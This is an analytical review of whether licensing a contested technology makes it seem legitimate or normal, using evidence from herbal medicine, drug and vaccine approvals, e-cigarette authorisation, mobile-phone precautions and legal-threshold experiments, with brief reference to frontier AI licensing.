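# Does licensing a contested technology normalise and legitimise it?

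## What a licence is, and what it would mean for one to legitimise a technology

A licence is official permission, usually with conditions, to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Governments license doctors, taxi drivers, pubs and oil companies, as well as some technologies that many people consider dangerous or wrong. Some critics object to the licence itself when it covers such a technology, arguing that official permission makes the technology respectable and so helps it grow. This objection has come up in medicine, energy and finance. It is also relevant to proposals to require companies to get a licence before they train frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

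A British dispute about herbal medicine shows the objection on a small scale. In 2011 the government proposed a statutory register of herbal practitioners but then reconsidered, and David Walker, the Deputy Chief Medical Officer, chaired a working group on the question. Most of the herbal practitioners in the group wanted statutory regulation, which they thought would protect the public by ensuring proper training. *Report on the Regulation of Herbal Medicines and Practitioners* (Walker, 2015) records that opponents thought regulation would confer "an inappropriate level of legitimacy" on a practice with poor scientific support. Critics of an earlier plan had made much the same point in their *Response to the Consultation on the Report to Ministers*, writing that regulation "lends prestige" and that practitioners would have gained it without having to show that they were competent.

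Walker advised against statutory regulation, though on other grounds. He asked whether it was a necessary and proportionate response to a threat to public safety, and found too little evidence of risk to justify it. He also found that the evidence of benefit was too weak to tell good practice from bad. He therefore did not need to settle whether a register would have made herbalism more respectable.

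The plan would also have changed the law in a way unrelated to respectability. Since April 2011 herbal practitioners have been unable to lawfully source unlicensed manufactured medicines for their patients, and the government had intended the register to restore that supply. Herbal practice might well have grown as a result, even if nobody thought better of it. Relaxing any prohibition can have this effect. The objection to licensing is that permission also changes what people believe, and that these changed beliefs contribute to the growth.

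### Licences and their neighbours

The American legal scholars Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, define a permit as an agency's discretionary permission to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit. The statute gives the agency this power, and the courts can review its use. The legislature first forbids an activity in general, and an official body then lifts the prohibition for particular people on particular terms. The label matters little, since the main American statute on administrative procedure defines "license" broadly enough to include certificates, registrations, charters and even exemptions.

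The default matters more. Under what Biber and Ruhl call a specific permit, nobody may act until the agency has approved an application, whereas a general permit lets everyone who meets its terms act until the agency withdraws its approval. The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State* gives the example of a very light general permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which lets people fill in wetlands under certain circumstances without filing any paperwork. Licensing can therefore range from almost no rule, as in that case, to almost a ban, when the agency hardly ever grants a specific permit.

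Colin Scott's *Licensing as a Tool of Regulation and Governance* divides a typical licensing scheme into four parts. People apply, which lets the government choose who may enter. Successful applicants receive a licence with conditions. The government monitors them, and it can punish breaches, at worst by revoking the licence. Scott regards revocation as harsher than prosecution because it stops a firm from trading, which a conviction usually does not.

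Under a ban, nobody can get permission. A moratorium is a ban that its makers intend to end or review, often at a set date. Registration is lighter than licensing. Koumenta (2024), in *Occupational regulation and social mobility in the UK*, describes it as a duty to give one's name and address to a regulator before starting work, with no test of skill. Certification is voluntary. British hairdressers and engineers can apply to a state-appointed body for a certificate of competence, but they may practise without one. Where there is no rule, anyone may start, subject only to the general law. These categories overlap. Scott points out that a government can attach conditions to a register until it works as a licence, and the herbal register, with its training standards, would have gone much of the way towards being one.

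Licences also differ in purpose. Some are facilitative: the government wants the activity to go ahead under conditions. Licences to extract coal, oil and gas are a strong example, since they often oblige the holder to develop the resource. Other licences exist to keep an activity rare, and a long and costly application can help by deterring people whose projects would do harm for little benefit. An observer could reasonably take the first kind as a sign of official enthusiasm, but the second kind is harder to read that way. A licence can show that an activity is supervised without showing that the government approves of it. Biber and Ruhl note that even a general permit conveys active supervision, whereas an exemption conveys the opposite.

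### Legitimate, normal, or both

Legitimising an activity means leading people to regard it as proper or rightful, while normalising it means leading them to regard it as ordinary, whether or not they approve. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Many people who disapprove of driving slightly above the speed limit still regard it as ordinary, and giving a kidney to a stranger is widely admired but very unusual.

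Legitimacy in this sense depends on what people believe. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines it as a widespread belief, among people subject to some power, that those who hold the power exercise it rightfully, and he distinguishes it sharply from performance. He argues that social media gave people far more access to audiences and information than older media had, yet the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules of speech. A licence that makes a technology safer might therefore leave its legitimacy unchanged.

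Abiri also doubts that law can produce legitimacy at will, writing that it "cannot manufacture trust". He thinks law can help if a recognised public body makes the rules, gives reasons that ordinary people can follow, and offers a real chance to challenge decisions. This argument is theoretical and has no measurements behind it. If it is right, the features that make a licensing scheme fair and accountable are also the ones most likely to make the licensed activity look rightful, which is awkward for anyone designing a licence.

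His discussion of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, suggests a limit on that effect. He argues that good procedure can persuade people that a platform moderates speech fairly without persuading them that a private company should have such power. Similarly, a licence might convince the public that a laboratory handles a dangerous technology carefully without convincing them that anyone should be developing it.

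In 1995 the sociologist Mark Suchman divided legitimacy into three kinds. *Beyond User Acceptance* (Harris-Lovett, Binz and colleagues, 2015) applies his scheme to the treatment of sewage to make drinking water, which many people find repellent. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from self-interest. A golfer, for example, may support a treatment plant because it will keep the course green in a drought. Moral legitimacy comes from a judgement about what is right or good for society, as when residents trust the plant because they know that its operators test the water constantly. Cognitive legitimacy, the kind closest to normalisation, comes from accepting something without consciously judging it. People who already recycle their bottles and newspapers may come to think of the plant as another form of recycling, and stop asking whether it should exist.

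Harris-Lovett and colleagues compared a scheme in Orange County, California, which never met organised opposition, with projects elsewhere in the state that struggled or failed. One of these, run by the Dublin San Ramon Services District, collapsed under public opposition after its facility had been built. Orange County's water district had worked on all three kinds of legitimacy, through citizens' committees and more than 1,200 public talks. The projects that met heavy opposition had relied almost entirely on good treatment technology. The evidence is modest, drawn from a few cases and 20 interviews with experts, and the study used press coverage and opposition groups as proxies for public opinion. But it suggests that complying with official standards is not enough to win public support. An official approval mainly supports moral legitimacy, by assuring people that procedures are sound,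 and perhaps pragmatic legitimacy, through trust in the organisation. It gives the golfer no new benefit and, at least at first, does not make the technology familiar.

### Five paths from permission to growth

Five ways a licence could help a technology are worth testing separately, because a licence might work in one way but not the others. The first two involve the general public, the third involves specialists, and the last two relate most directly to further development.

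People may take a licence as evidence that the thing is safe. In 2023 the House of Commons Treasury Committee feared that regulating consumer crypto trading as a financial service would create a "halo" and lead consumers to think it safer than it was, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Treasury Committee published government's response to Regulating Crypto report* (2023). The government disagreed and kept to its plan to regulate it that way. But the reassurance a licence gives need not be false. Scott calls an occupational licence a "government badge of recognition", which helps customers who cannot judge quality for themselves when the regulation is good and misleads them when it is poor. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, also counts trust among the benefits of well-designed licensing. Evidence that a licence raises confidence therefore supports the objection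 only where people become more confident than the actual level of safety justifies.

A licence may also change perceived norms, which are a person's beliefs about what others do or approve of, as distinct from the person's own attitudes. For example, British law allows research on human embryos under licence. Someone with doubts about such research might infer from the law that most people in Britain accept it, and stop voicing her doubts in public even though she still has them.

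Professional norms are a separate matter, because a practice can gain standing among specialists while the public pays no attention. Koumenta reports that osteopaths and chiropractors persuaded the British state to license them in the early 1990s in order to bring their status into line with that of conventional medicine. In a laboratory science, the equivalent would be a young researcher who enters a field her supervisor once warned her against, because it now has a regulator and an approved way of working.

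A licence can settle what the law allows, which may attract investors. Legitimacy itself may also attract resources. *Institutional dynamics and technology legitimacy* (Markard, Wirth and Truffer, 2016) argues that technologies need legitimacy to mobilise the resources they need to grow, and traces its rise and fall for German biogas between 1990 and 2012. But Biber and Ruhl describe permits as barriers to entry, with fixed costs that weigh most on small firms and favour those already in the market. A licensing scheme could thus enrich a few incumbents while the field as a whole grew more slowly.

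The last path is boundary widening, the extension of a scheme to uses it first excluded. Once a regulator, a procedure and a group of licence holders exist, asking for one more permitted use may be easier than asking for the first. Licence holders have reason to ask for more and to defend what they have, since a licence can be a valuable asset. Yet boundaries can also tighten. Koumenta observes that nothing stops regulators from regularly raising the entry requirements of a licensed occupation, and gives the example of British care-home managers, who by 2005 needed a management qualification as well as the care or social work qualification that had previously been enough.

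### Why rising support proves little

If surveys show growing support for a technology after a government licenses it, the licence may not be the cause. Governments tend to license technologies that are already gaining acceptance, so support might have risen anyway. This is a selection problem, because licensed technologies differ from unlicensed ones before any licence is granted.

Uber, for example, supported state regulation of ride-hailing in New Hampshire in 2016, and almost every American state had a dedicated law by 2018 (Leenes, 2026, *Regulating the new*). Google's self-driving car programme pressed Congress for national rules in the same period. Leenes adds that companies in this position want rules that suit them. When the state ride-hailing laws passed, the services were already carrying passengers and the industry was large enough to lobby. Any later gain in public comfort could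 have come from the laws, the lobbying, or more people having taken a ride.

Herbal medicine shows how easy the mistake would be. Walker cites an estimate that up to a fifth of the British population use herbal products at some time in their lives, even though Britain has no statutory register of herbal practitioners. If the government had set one up in 2011, a critic could have cited that figure as proof of the register's effect. Walker's reasons for refusing reveal a second source of bias. He thought the evidence was too weak to establish standards for statutory regulation. If other officials reason as he did, licensed practices will tend to have better evidence behind them, and people may respect them for that evidence rather than for the licence.

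Selection can also hide an effect. When a government introduces licensing after a scandal, support for the technology is already falling and may keep falling for a time, whatever effect the licence has. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing similar places that licensed the same technology at different times, or by running experiments that randomly vary what people are told about the law. Experiments avoid the selection problem, but they mostly measure first reactions, and normalisation is slow.

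### Compared with what?

The effect of a licence also depends on what would have happened without it. Scott notes that the same licensing scheme can look like deregulation or like new regulation. Licensing alcohol sales looks more liberal than policing them but stricter than a free market. As European governments gave up public ownership, they licensed private electricity and telephone companies, which loosened state control but also imposed new rules.

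| Without the licence there would have been | Likely effect of the licence on the amount of activity | Likely effect on how people regard it |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting ban | More, because some people may now act | More legitimate, since permission replaces refusal |
| A moratorium, followed by open access | More at first, less later if the conditions last | Unclear |
| No rule | Less, unless legal certainty draws in investors | Mixed: conditions mark it as hazardous, approval marks the holders as fit |

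These are expectations rather than findings, and the two effects in the last row can go in different directions. For example, European rules on herbal products, which took full effect in Britain in 2011, effectively banned the sale of large-scale manufactured herbal medicines without a licence or registration. By the time Walker reported, over 300 products had obtained the registration, a small percentage of those in use. The rules narrowed the lawful market but gave the remaining products an official mark they had previously lacked.

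The campaign against live facial recognition in Britain centred on the same issue. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that wanted a ban, argued in *Regulation would be a life raft for live facial recognition* (2019) that regulation would protect the companies selling the technology by giving them a defined space in which to operate. Yet in the same article the group complained that government inaction had "read as a green light to many", above all to the police, and that shopping centres, museums and casinos were using the cameras too. On this account, the absence of rules had been normalising the technology for years. A joint letter of 2024 in Statewatch's *UK call for serious meaningful protection from police facial recognition technology*, signed by Big Brother Watch's director among others, criticised the previous government for failing to introduce a legal framework to limit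 and regulate the technology.

The two positions are compatible, because someone who expects a ban will see regulation as a concession, while someone who expects the cameras to keep spreading without a ban will see it as a restraint. A ban was a real possibility in 2019, since San Francisco, Somerville and Oakland had already adopted one, according to Big Brother Watch. By then British police had been using the technology for four years and still called their use a trial.

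## Whether official approval makes people think a technology is safe

Most people cannot test a drug or vaccine themselves, so official approval gives them a basis for judging it. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, argue that a strict regulator can therefore lead people to use more of the products it controls. Their mathematical model, published as *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (2010), describes approval regulation, in which a firm may sell a product only after tests that a regulator has judged sufficient. Drug regulation works roughly this way. The American legal scholar Elizabeth Warren began proposing similar safety regulation for financial products such as mortgages and credit cards in 2007, and the idea drew considerable attention after the 2008 financial crisis.

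### How a veto can create confidence

In the model, nobody knows the product's quality for certain. Quality is a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the chance that the product works on any one occasion. The firm has a rough idea of it, as if it had watched the product in *n* trials and counted the successes. The number of successes is the firm's "type", and dividing it by *n* gives the expected quality. There are two possible types, which differ by one success. The regulator knows *n* but not the type.

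The firm can then run up to two tests. Each costs money and has a public result, success or failure. The firm may submit the product before testing, after one test or after two, or it may withdraw. The regulator accepts or rejects whatever the firm submits. The firm profits from any product it can sell, and more from a better one, whereas the regulator gains only if quality exceeds a standard, *k*, which neither type can meet without testing. The two sides therefore disagree only about how good a product has to be.

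Suppose *n* is 8, *k* is 0.39, and the firm has either 2 or 3 past successes. Each new test adds one to the number of trials, and each success also adds one to the number of successes.

| New test results | Better type (3 in 8) | Worse type (2 in 8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/8 = 0.375, fails | 2/8 = 0.25, fails |
| One success | 4/9 = 0.444, passes | 3/9 = 0.333, fails |
| One success and one failure | 4/10 = 0.4, passes | 3/10 = 0.3, fails |
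| Two successes | 5/10 = 0.5, passes | 4/10 = 0.4, passes |

If the regulator knew the firm's type, it could take its decision directly from the table. In the model, it has to judge from the test results alone. If it initially considers the two types equally likely, one success shifts the odds to three to two in favour of the better type, which succeeds more often. The expected quality of a product with one success is then 0.4, so the regulator approves it, although some of these products come from the worse type and would have been rejected if the regulator had known the firm's type. A more pessimistic regulator, which initially gives the better type only a one in four chance, expects a quality of 0.37 after one success. It cannot approve every such product, and some or all firms have to test again.

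Without the veto, neither type would test, because testing costs money and the firm could sell the product anyway. The tests sort products imperfectly but don't improve them, and the average quality of those that firms submit often ends up exactly at *k*. On average, the tests also make everyone's estimate of a product's quality more certain. If the better type has one success and one failure, for example, the variance (a measure of uncertainty) falls from 0.026 to 0.022. But two successes for the worse type are surprising enough to raise the variance slightly, from 0.021 to 0.022.

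In the last step, consumers use one product at a time, learn from experience how good it is, and may switch to another or to an option whose value they already know. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that people switch to good products sooner when approval has reduced their initial uncertainty, even if the regulated product looks slightly worse at first than an unregulated rival. So use can rise even if the regulator has barely improved the quality of products on sale.

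Consumers in the model lose something when they abandon a product, so a mistaken switch leaves them worse off. They do not dislike risk as such, and if they could try a new product and go back without losing anything, uncertainty might make it more attractive, since they could keep it if it turned out well and drop it if it did not.

In this model, people use more of a product because they know more about it, and nobody has misled them. This holds in practice only if the tests are unbiased and everyone can see the results, so that a firm cannot run ten tests and show only the best two. Consumers also have to hear about the results and believe them. Carpenter and colleagues accept that much of the benefit disappears if people think the firm has deceived the regulator or colluded with it. They leave out sudden disasters, such as an exploding toaster, and the biases that lead people to misread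 evidence.

Higher use is also much weaker evidence that approval has done good when a technology endangers people who cannot decline it, such as bystanders. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant bears its risks whether or not she trusts its licence, and greater confidence among the plant's customers may only increase her exposure.

A licence that requires no tests would give people no new information, so any reassurance they took from it would be unjustified. British MPs feared this when they warned of a "halo" around crypto trading.

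### Drugs that doctors could already prescribe

It is hard to test the model on first approvals, because a new drug has no sales until the regulator approves it. In *The Market-Expanding Role of Regulatory Approval in Medicine*, Berger, Chandra and Garthwaite (2026) instead studied later approvals. Once the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved a drug for one use, doctors may also prescribe it "off-label" for others, and the manufacturer can later apply for approval of one of those uses. The later approval gives doctors no new legal power to prescribe, but Berger and colleagues found that it raised use of the drug for the newly approved disease by 25 percent within a year. The rise was larger where off-label use had been small, and further approvals for the same disease brought smaller increases.

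*Regulatory Approval and Expanded Market Size* (Berger, Chandra and Garthwaite, 2021), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. The researchers used several thousand drug labels and letters to compile a list of FDA approvals from 1995 to 2019, which they combined with claims from a large American health insurer. Their main sample contained 245 later approvals for 129 drugs. For each approval, they tracked the share of the drug's new patients who had the disease it covered, from ten quarters before approval to six quarters after. One example is the cancer drug Keytruda, which the FDA approved for melanoma in 2014 and for a type of lung cancer in 2015. If approval increases use, lung cancer patients should make up a larger share of new Keytruda patients soon after the 2015 approval.

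In this earlier version, the share was flat at just under 10 percent before approval, then rose by 4.1 percentage points between the quarter before approval and the quarter after. That is a rise of 43 percent, well above the published 25 percent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The share rose by 5.5 points when the new disease was medically unlike those the drug was already approved for, and by 2.4 points when it was similar. When the FDA approved a new course of treatment for a disease already on the label, the share did not change significantly. This pattern is roughly what the model predicts, since an official decision should matter most when doctors know least.

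The share rose by about 5 points at approval, but by only about 1 point when firms registered the trials behind an approval, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. This suggests that doctors were responding to the approval rather than to news that the firm was testing the drug. The increase was also about the same for drugs that insurers usually restrict as for those they restrict less, which makes it less likely that doctors prescribed more because insurers had become readier to pay.

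These checks do not fully isolate the effect of official endorsement. Berger and colleagues had no systematic record of when trial results came out, so some of the response may have been to the results. Approval also lets a manufacturer advertise the new use, but the jump came quickly and the share did not keep growing, which suggests advertising was not the main cause. Manufacturers also chose which uses to submit, presumably those with the best commercial prospects.

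The study is strong evidence that approval can increase use even when it doesn't change what doctors are allowed to do. It is weaker evidence about perceived safety, because the FDA has usually dealt with a drug's safety at its first approval, and later approvals mainly concern whether the drug works for another disease.

### Full approval of the Pfizer vaccine

The COVID-19 vaccines offered a more direct test of whether approval reassures people about safety. Americans had been receiving Pfizer's vaccine under an emergency authorisation for months when the FDA gave it full approval on 23 August 2021. In a poll that June by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation, about half of those who wanted to "wait and see" said that full approval of a vaccine would make them more likely to get vaccinated.

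To estimate the effect of approval, Bailey and Wilson (2022), in *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval*, compared the number of doses Americans received with a projection of how many they would have received without it. They based the projection on the American trend over the previous month and the number of vaccinations in Britain, where the FDA has no authority. They ended the comparison just before 9 September, when the Biden administration announced a vaccine mandate that would also have affected vaccinations.

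Americans received about 3.5 million (36 percent) more doses than projected over those two weeks or so. But 1.2 million (16 percent) fewer people than projected started vaccination, while doses that completed a course were 77 percent higher than projected. The extra doses therefore seem to have gone mostly to people who had already accepted one dose. First doses are the better measure of whether approval wins over doubters, and the shortfall in them counts against that claim.

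Bailey and Wilson suggest that some unvaccinated people distrusted the government, and that others may have put off a rival vaccine to reconsider Pfizer's. Approval may have reassured people who had misgivings after their first dose or had not got round to booking a second. But anyone who had a first Pfizer dose at the start of August was due a second around the time of the approval anyway, so part of the 77 percent may be unrelated to the FDA's decision. The overall estimate also depends on the method, falling from 36 to 20 percent when the researchers left out the British figures.

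Cohen's CNN report, *Full FDA approval of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine had only a modest impact*, describes a simpler comparison between brands by the US health department. Between 23 August and 3 September, average daily doses of Pfizer's vaccine rose by 16 percent, from 575,000 to 668,000. Doses of Moderna's vaccine, which still had only emergency authorisation, rose by 5 percent. Moderna's doses had been rising faster than Pfizer's in the weeks before, which makes it more likely that approval increased Pfizer vaccinations. But the increase was short-lived, and both averages began to fall after 4 September.

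When the Kaiser Family Foundation polled recently vaccinated people that September, 15 percent called full approval a major reason for getting vaccinated and only 2 percent called it the main one. More cited the Delta variant, full hospitals, or an employer's requirement. The contrast with the June poll is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people whether a licence would change their minds. People may sincerely say they are waiting for official approval, then find when it comes that they had other reasons for waiting.

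Several things could explain why approval affected the use of off-label drugs so much more than the uptake of first vaccine doses. Doctors made most of the drug decisions, and they have professional reasons to follow the FDA and apply what they learn to many patients. People decided about the vaccine for themselves. They had also had months to consider the evidence, so those still unvaccinated in August were disproportionately people it had failed to persuade. The vaccine was also much more contested than a typical new use for a drug, and people who distrust the government have little reason to be reassured by one of its agencies.

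The periods also differ, since Berger and colleagues measured effects over a year. Becca Siegel, an adviser to the health department, told Cohen that approval might still persuade people slowly, in combination with other things. We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most. But the vaccine is the closer comparison for the contested technologies that people who object to licensing usually have in mind. The vaccine case suggests that approval may do more to reassure people who have partly accepted a technology than to persuade those who reject it.

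### What people took e-cigarette authorisation to mean

People can also misread an approval without wanting the product any more than before. The FDA began authorising e-cigarettes in 2021. It assesses whether a product is likely to protect public health overall, weighing the smokers who might switch to it against the non-users who might start using it. Authorisation makes an e-cigarette legal to sell, but it does not mean the FDA considers it safe.

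For *Perceptions of FDA-authorized e-cigarettes and use interest among young adults* (2024), La Capria, Hamilton-Moseley and colleagues interviewed 25 people aged 18 to 29 who did not use tobacco but had not firmly ruled out e-cigarettes. The interviewers showed them pictures of authorised products and asked what FDA authorisation meant. Many took it to mean approval, and spoke of laboratory testing and quality control. Most thought the authorised products were less harmful than the other e-cigarettes they saw around them. Many said they had never heard of the FDA authorising e-cigarettes, so they were probably guessing from what they knew of its work on drugs.

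La Capria and colleagues treat this as a misunderstanding that the FDA should correct. It is close to what critics of licensing predict, because people gave a limited legal permission a meaning the regulator had not intended. The FDA's strictness may even have encouraged this interpretation. It had authorised a little over 20 products and refused more than a million, and permission that is so hard to get can easily look like a mark of quality.

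Yet almost none of the participants wanted to use the authorised products. They thought all e-cigarettes were harmful, found the authorised ones ugly and disliked their tobacco flavour. Most were still uninterested when asked to imagine authorised products in fruit or sweet flavours. The authorisation seems to have changed how they ranked e-cigarettes against each other without making vaping attractive. A few participants, though, were interested in trying an authorised product, partly because they thought it less harmful, and a small minority of a whole population can still be a lot of people.

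The interviews took place on the campus of the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, where people may have been reluctant to admit an interest in vaping. All participants came from Maryland, the state with the lowest rate of e-cigarette use. The study therefore gives a good idea of how people interpret an authorisation but a poor estimate of how many would act on it.

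By May 2026 the FDA had authorised flavoured e-cigarettes with technology meant to stop minors using them. In *FDA Authorization of Age-Gated Flavored E-Cigarette Products is Key Test Case*, a statement for the anti-tobacco organisation Truth Initiative, Crosby (2026) points out that illegal flavoured products remain widely available. If young people take up the authorised products, it will matter whether they would otherwise have bought illegal ones or none.

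### When precautions make people more worried

Licensing could also make a technology seem more dangerous, because people may reason that the government would not demand special permission for something harmless. Labels on genetically modified food could suggest danger in the same way. The best evidence comes from experiments about mobile phones and their masts, whose electromagnetic fields have no established harmful effects below the legal limits.

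Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, gave short texts to 246 people, mostly students, at the University of Innsbruck. Everyone read that an international commission considered the existing exposure limits for mobile phones and masts adequate. Some people also read about one of three precautions: keeping exposure from phones as low as possible, keeping masts away from schools and hospitals, or adopting tighter limits, as Switzerland had. All three of these groups reported feeling more threatened than the group that read about no precaution, although the difference for the first precaution fell just short of statistical significance. Telling people that some scientists doubted the existing protection made no measurable difference.

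In a second experiment, with 84 people, the precaution was to involve residents in choosing sites for masts. Reading a sentence about this did not significantly raise participants' sense of threat, but it lowered their trust that the authorities were protecting public health. This suggests that consultation may not reassure people, though the sample was small and the participants did not take part in a consultation.

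Later research has been mixed. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* lists several experiments in which precautions raised perceived risk, but also one in which people became more worried after reading a brochure on the subject, whether or not it mentioned precautions. Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, failed to reproduce the effect of precautions. Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2025), in *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, report that a 2020 systematic review found no significant effect on how people rated the risk of these fields in general, but small increases for phones and masts. Their own experiment on 5G, with 1,448 people in Germany and Greece, found an increase on only one measure of risk, and only in Germany.

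The largest of these recent tests had 2,169 participants, again in Germany and Greece. Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, gave some participants basic information and others the same text plus advice on reducing their own exposure, for instance by using a headset. The advice did not significantly increase worry or reduce trust. But people who read it rated using a phone without precautions as more dangerous (4.26 on a seven-point scale, against 3.90), which is a reasonable conclusion to draw from being told that precautions help.

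A third group also read an explanation of why authorities take precautions against unproven risks. This group was more worried than the one given only basic information (3.61 against 3.31), although the researchers had hoped the explanation would calm people. The differences between countries were far larger than any of these effects. Greek participants averaged 4.30 for worry and German participants 2.55, so people's existing views of phones and their governments mattered much more than what they had just read.

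The newer experiments tested something different from the older ones, so they do not simply overturn them. Wiedemann and Schütz mostly described measures that authorities take or communities demand, while the two recent studies gave advice that people could follow themselves. In the 2026 study, those who received the advice felt more able to reduce their own exposure, which may have offset any alarm. A licence is more like the official measures, since it gives ordinary people nothing to do. The case that licensing would alarm them therefore rests mainly on the older experiments, which were smaller and relied heavily on students.

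## Whether legal permission changes what people think is acceptable

People can believe that a technology is safe and still think it wrong. Critics of licensing fear that official permission will weaken this moral objection too. In 1996 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the "expressive function" of law, its power to shape social norms as well as to punish. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2021) reviews other scholars' later attempts to explain where that power comes from.

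Richard McAdams argues that people treat a law as evidence of what others think. A legislature has good reason to know what voters will accept, so someone who learns that it has permitted cannabis shops may conclude that most people don't mind them. Robert Cooter suggests that people feel bound to obey the law because it is the law, and so condemn whatever is illegal and accept whatever is legal. Eric Posner's view is that people who break the law reveal something about their character.

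McAdams's explanation would support the critics' claim that a licence changes perceived norms. Posner's explanation implies a smaller change. When a licence replaces a ban, licence holders no longer face the disgrace of breaking the law, but anyone who goes ahead without a licence still looks bad.

### Acts just inside and just outside the law

Governments tend to permit what people already accept, which makes it hard to tell whether legal permission changes opinion. To avoid this problem, Lane and colleagues studied laws with a numerical limit. Driving at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 69, so without a speed limit people should judge the two almost the same. If they judge them very differently when the limit is 70, the law is the likely cause.

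The published version of Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger's *Law and Norms* (2023) covers about 7,000 people in Britain, the US and China. The 2021 version, which describes the method in detail, covers about 5,800 people in Britain and China. Participants read short stories about five acts with a legal limit, mixed with ten other stories that helped to hide the purpose of the experiment. Each participant saw only one version of each story, with the act either just within the legal limit or just outside it, and the character always knew the law.

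The researchers measured perceived norms rather than personal attitudes by rewarding participants for correctly judging other people's views. In one method, participants rated how socially appropriate an act was on a four-point scale and could win £30 if they chose the most common answer. This rewarded them for reporting the norm, but they could also match each other by calling every legal act appropriate and every illegal one inappropriate. The second method avoided this problem by asking one group for its own opinions, with no reward for any particular answer, and asking another group to guess the most common opinion in the first, with a chance to win £30 for a correct guess.

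The ratings run from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate) in steps of about 0.67. The table shows how far the average rating in Britain fell between the two versions of a story that were closest to the limit. The ranges cover different samples and methods.

| Act | British limit | Fall in rating in Britain | Effect of the law among Chinese students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex with a younger person | 16 years | 0.74 to 0.96 | Weaker |
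| Selling alcohol to a youth | 18 years | 0.86 to 1.10 | Weaker |
| Bringing in undeclared cash | €10,000 | 0.86 to 0.97 | Strong |
| Driving after drinking | 0.08% blood alcohol | 0.38 to 0.61 | Not statistically significant |
| Speeding on a motorway | 70 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 | Strong |

In the alcohol story, a two-month difference in the customer's age lowered the rating by more than one step. The driving laws influenced ratings less in Britain, and the speed limit had no statistically significant effect among British students. British participants thought that people often break these laws by accident and that the police struggle to measure the offence accurately. But Chinese students responded strongly to the speed limit, so the effect seems to depend on the country as well as the act.

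Lane and colleagues ran another experiment, with 1,554 people, to check whether participants were reacting to any prominent number rather than to the law. They added unofficial limits to the stories, such as a petition for a speed limit of 75 or a panel of scientists who favoured a lower alcohol limit. In seven of ten tests the unofficial limit made no significant difference. For undeclared cash it had a quarter of the effect of the legal limit, and in one speeding test it slightly raised the rating of faster driving. Only the scientists' alcohol limit had as much effect as the law, and only under one of the two payment methods. Official status therefore seems to influence people's judgements in a way that expert or popular opinion usually does not.

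Lane and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical version of Posner's idea. In a simplified example, shopkeepers' concern for others is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A shopkeeper who sells alcohol to a youth gains 1.1 but loses 0.5 in reputation, plus an amount equal to her own concern, because she dislikes doing harm. Shopkeepers whose concern is below 0.6 will sell, and their average concern is 0.3. If the sale is illegal and carries an expected penalty of 0.2, only shopkeepers below 0.4 will sell, and their average is 0.2. Neighbours who see an illegal sale can therefore reasonably think worse of the seller, even if the sale does no more harm than a legal one.

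A further experiment supports this explanation. Participants expected characters who had broken the law to be less honest and trustworthy in other situations, such as when a cashier gave them too much change. The difference was again smaller for the driving offences.

In their model, the researchers assume that people learn nothing about what others think from the exact position of a legal limit. They accept that their design therefore cannot test explanations like McAdams's. The design also measures the law's effect only at the limit itself. The experiments are strong evidence that illegality makes an act look worse, but they do not show that legalising a whole activity makes people think better of it.

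The scenario closest to licensing comes from a follow-up with about 4,000 people in Texas and Florida, reported in *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?* (Goerges, Lane and colleagues, 2023). In this scenario, presented to people in Florida, a patient buys medical marijuana from a licensed outlet, which brings his stock to just under or just over the legal maximum of four ounces. Going over the limit lowered the rating by about 0.55 when the buyer was African American and about 0.41 when he was White American, a difference that could be due to chance. The drink-driving and speed limits had weaker effects in Florida.

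People would probably judge a laboratory that broke its licence conditions more harshly than one that kept to them, even if both ran nearly the same risk. If the technology was previously legal without a licence, the main effect of licensing on what people find acceptable might be to stigmatise unlicensed work.

### A ruling that changed beliefs about other people

McAdams's explanation predicts that a prominent legal decision will change perceived norms. The US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, surveyed the same 1,063 people five times in the months around the ruling. Immediately afterwards, people perceived more public support for same-sex marriage than before and more strongly expected that support to keep growing. Their own opinions did not measurably change.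 The rise in perceived support was still there weeks later and did not depend on people's politics, according to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017).

Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck had also run an experiment with 1,673 people. Some read that experts expected the court to rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and others read that experts expected the opposite. The first group gave higher estimates of public support and expressed more favourable attitudes. It isn't clear why attitudes moved in the experiment but not after the real ruling. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard explains that other beliefs, such as religious ones, keep people's opinions from changing. A brief shift in people's answers straight after reading something may not last outside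 the experiment.

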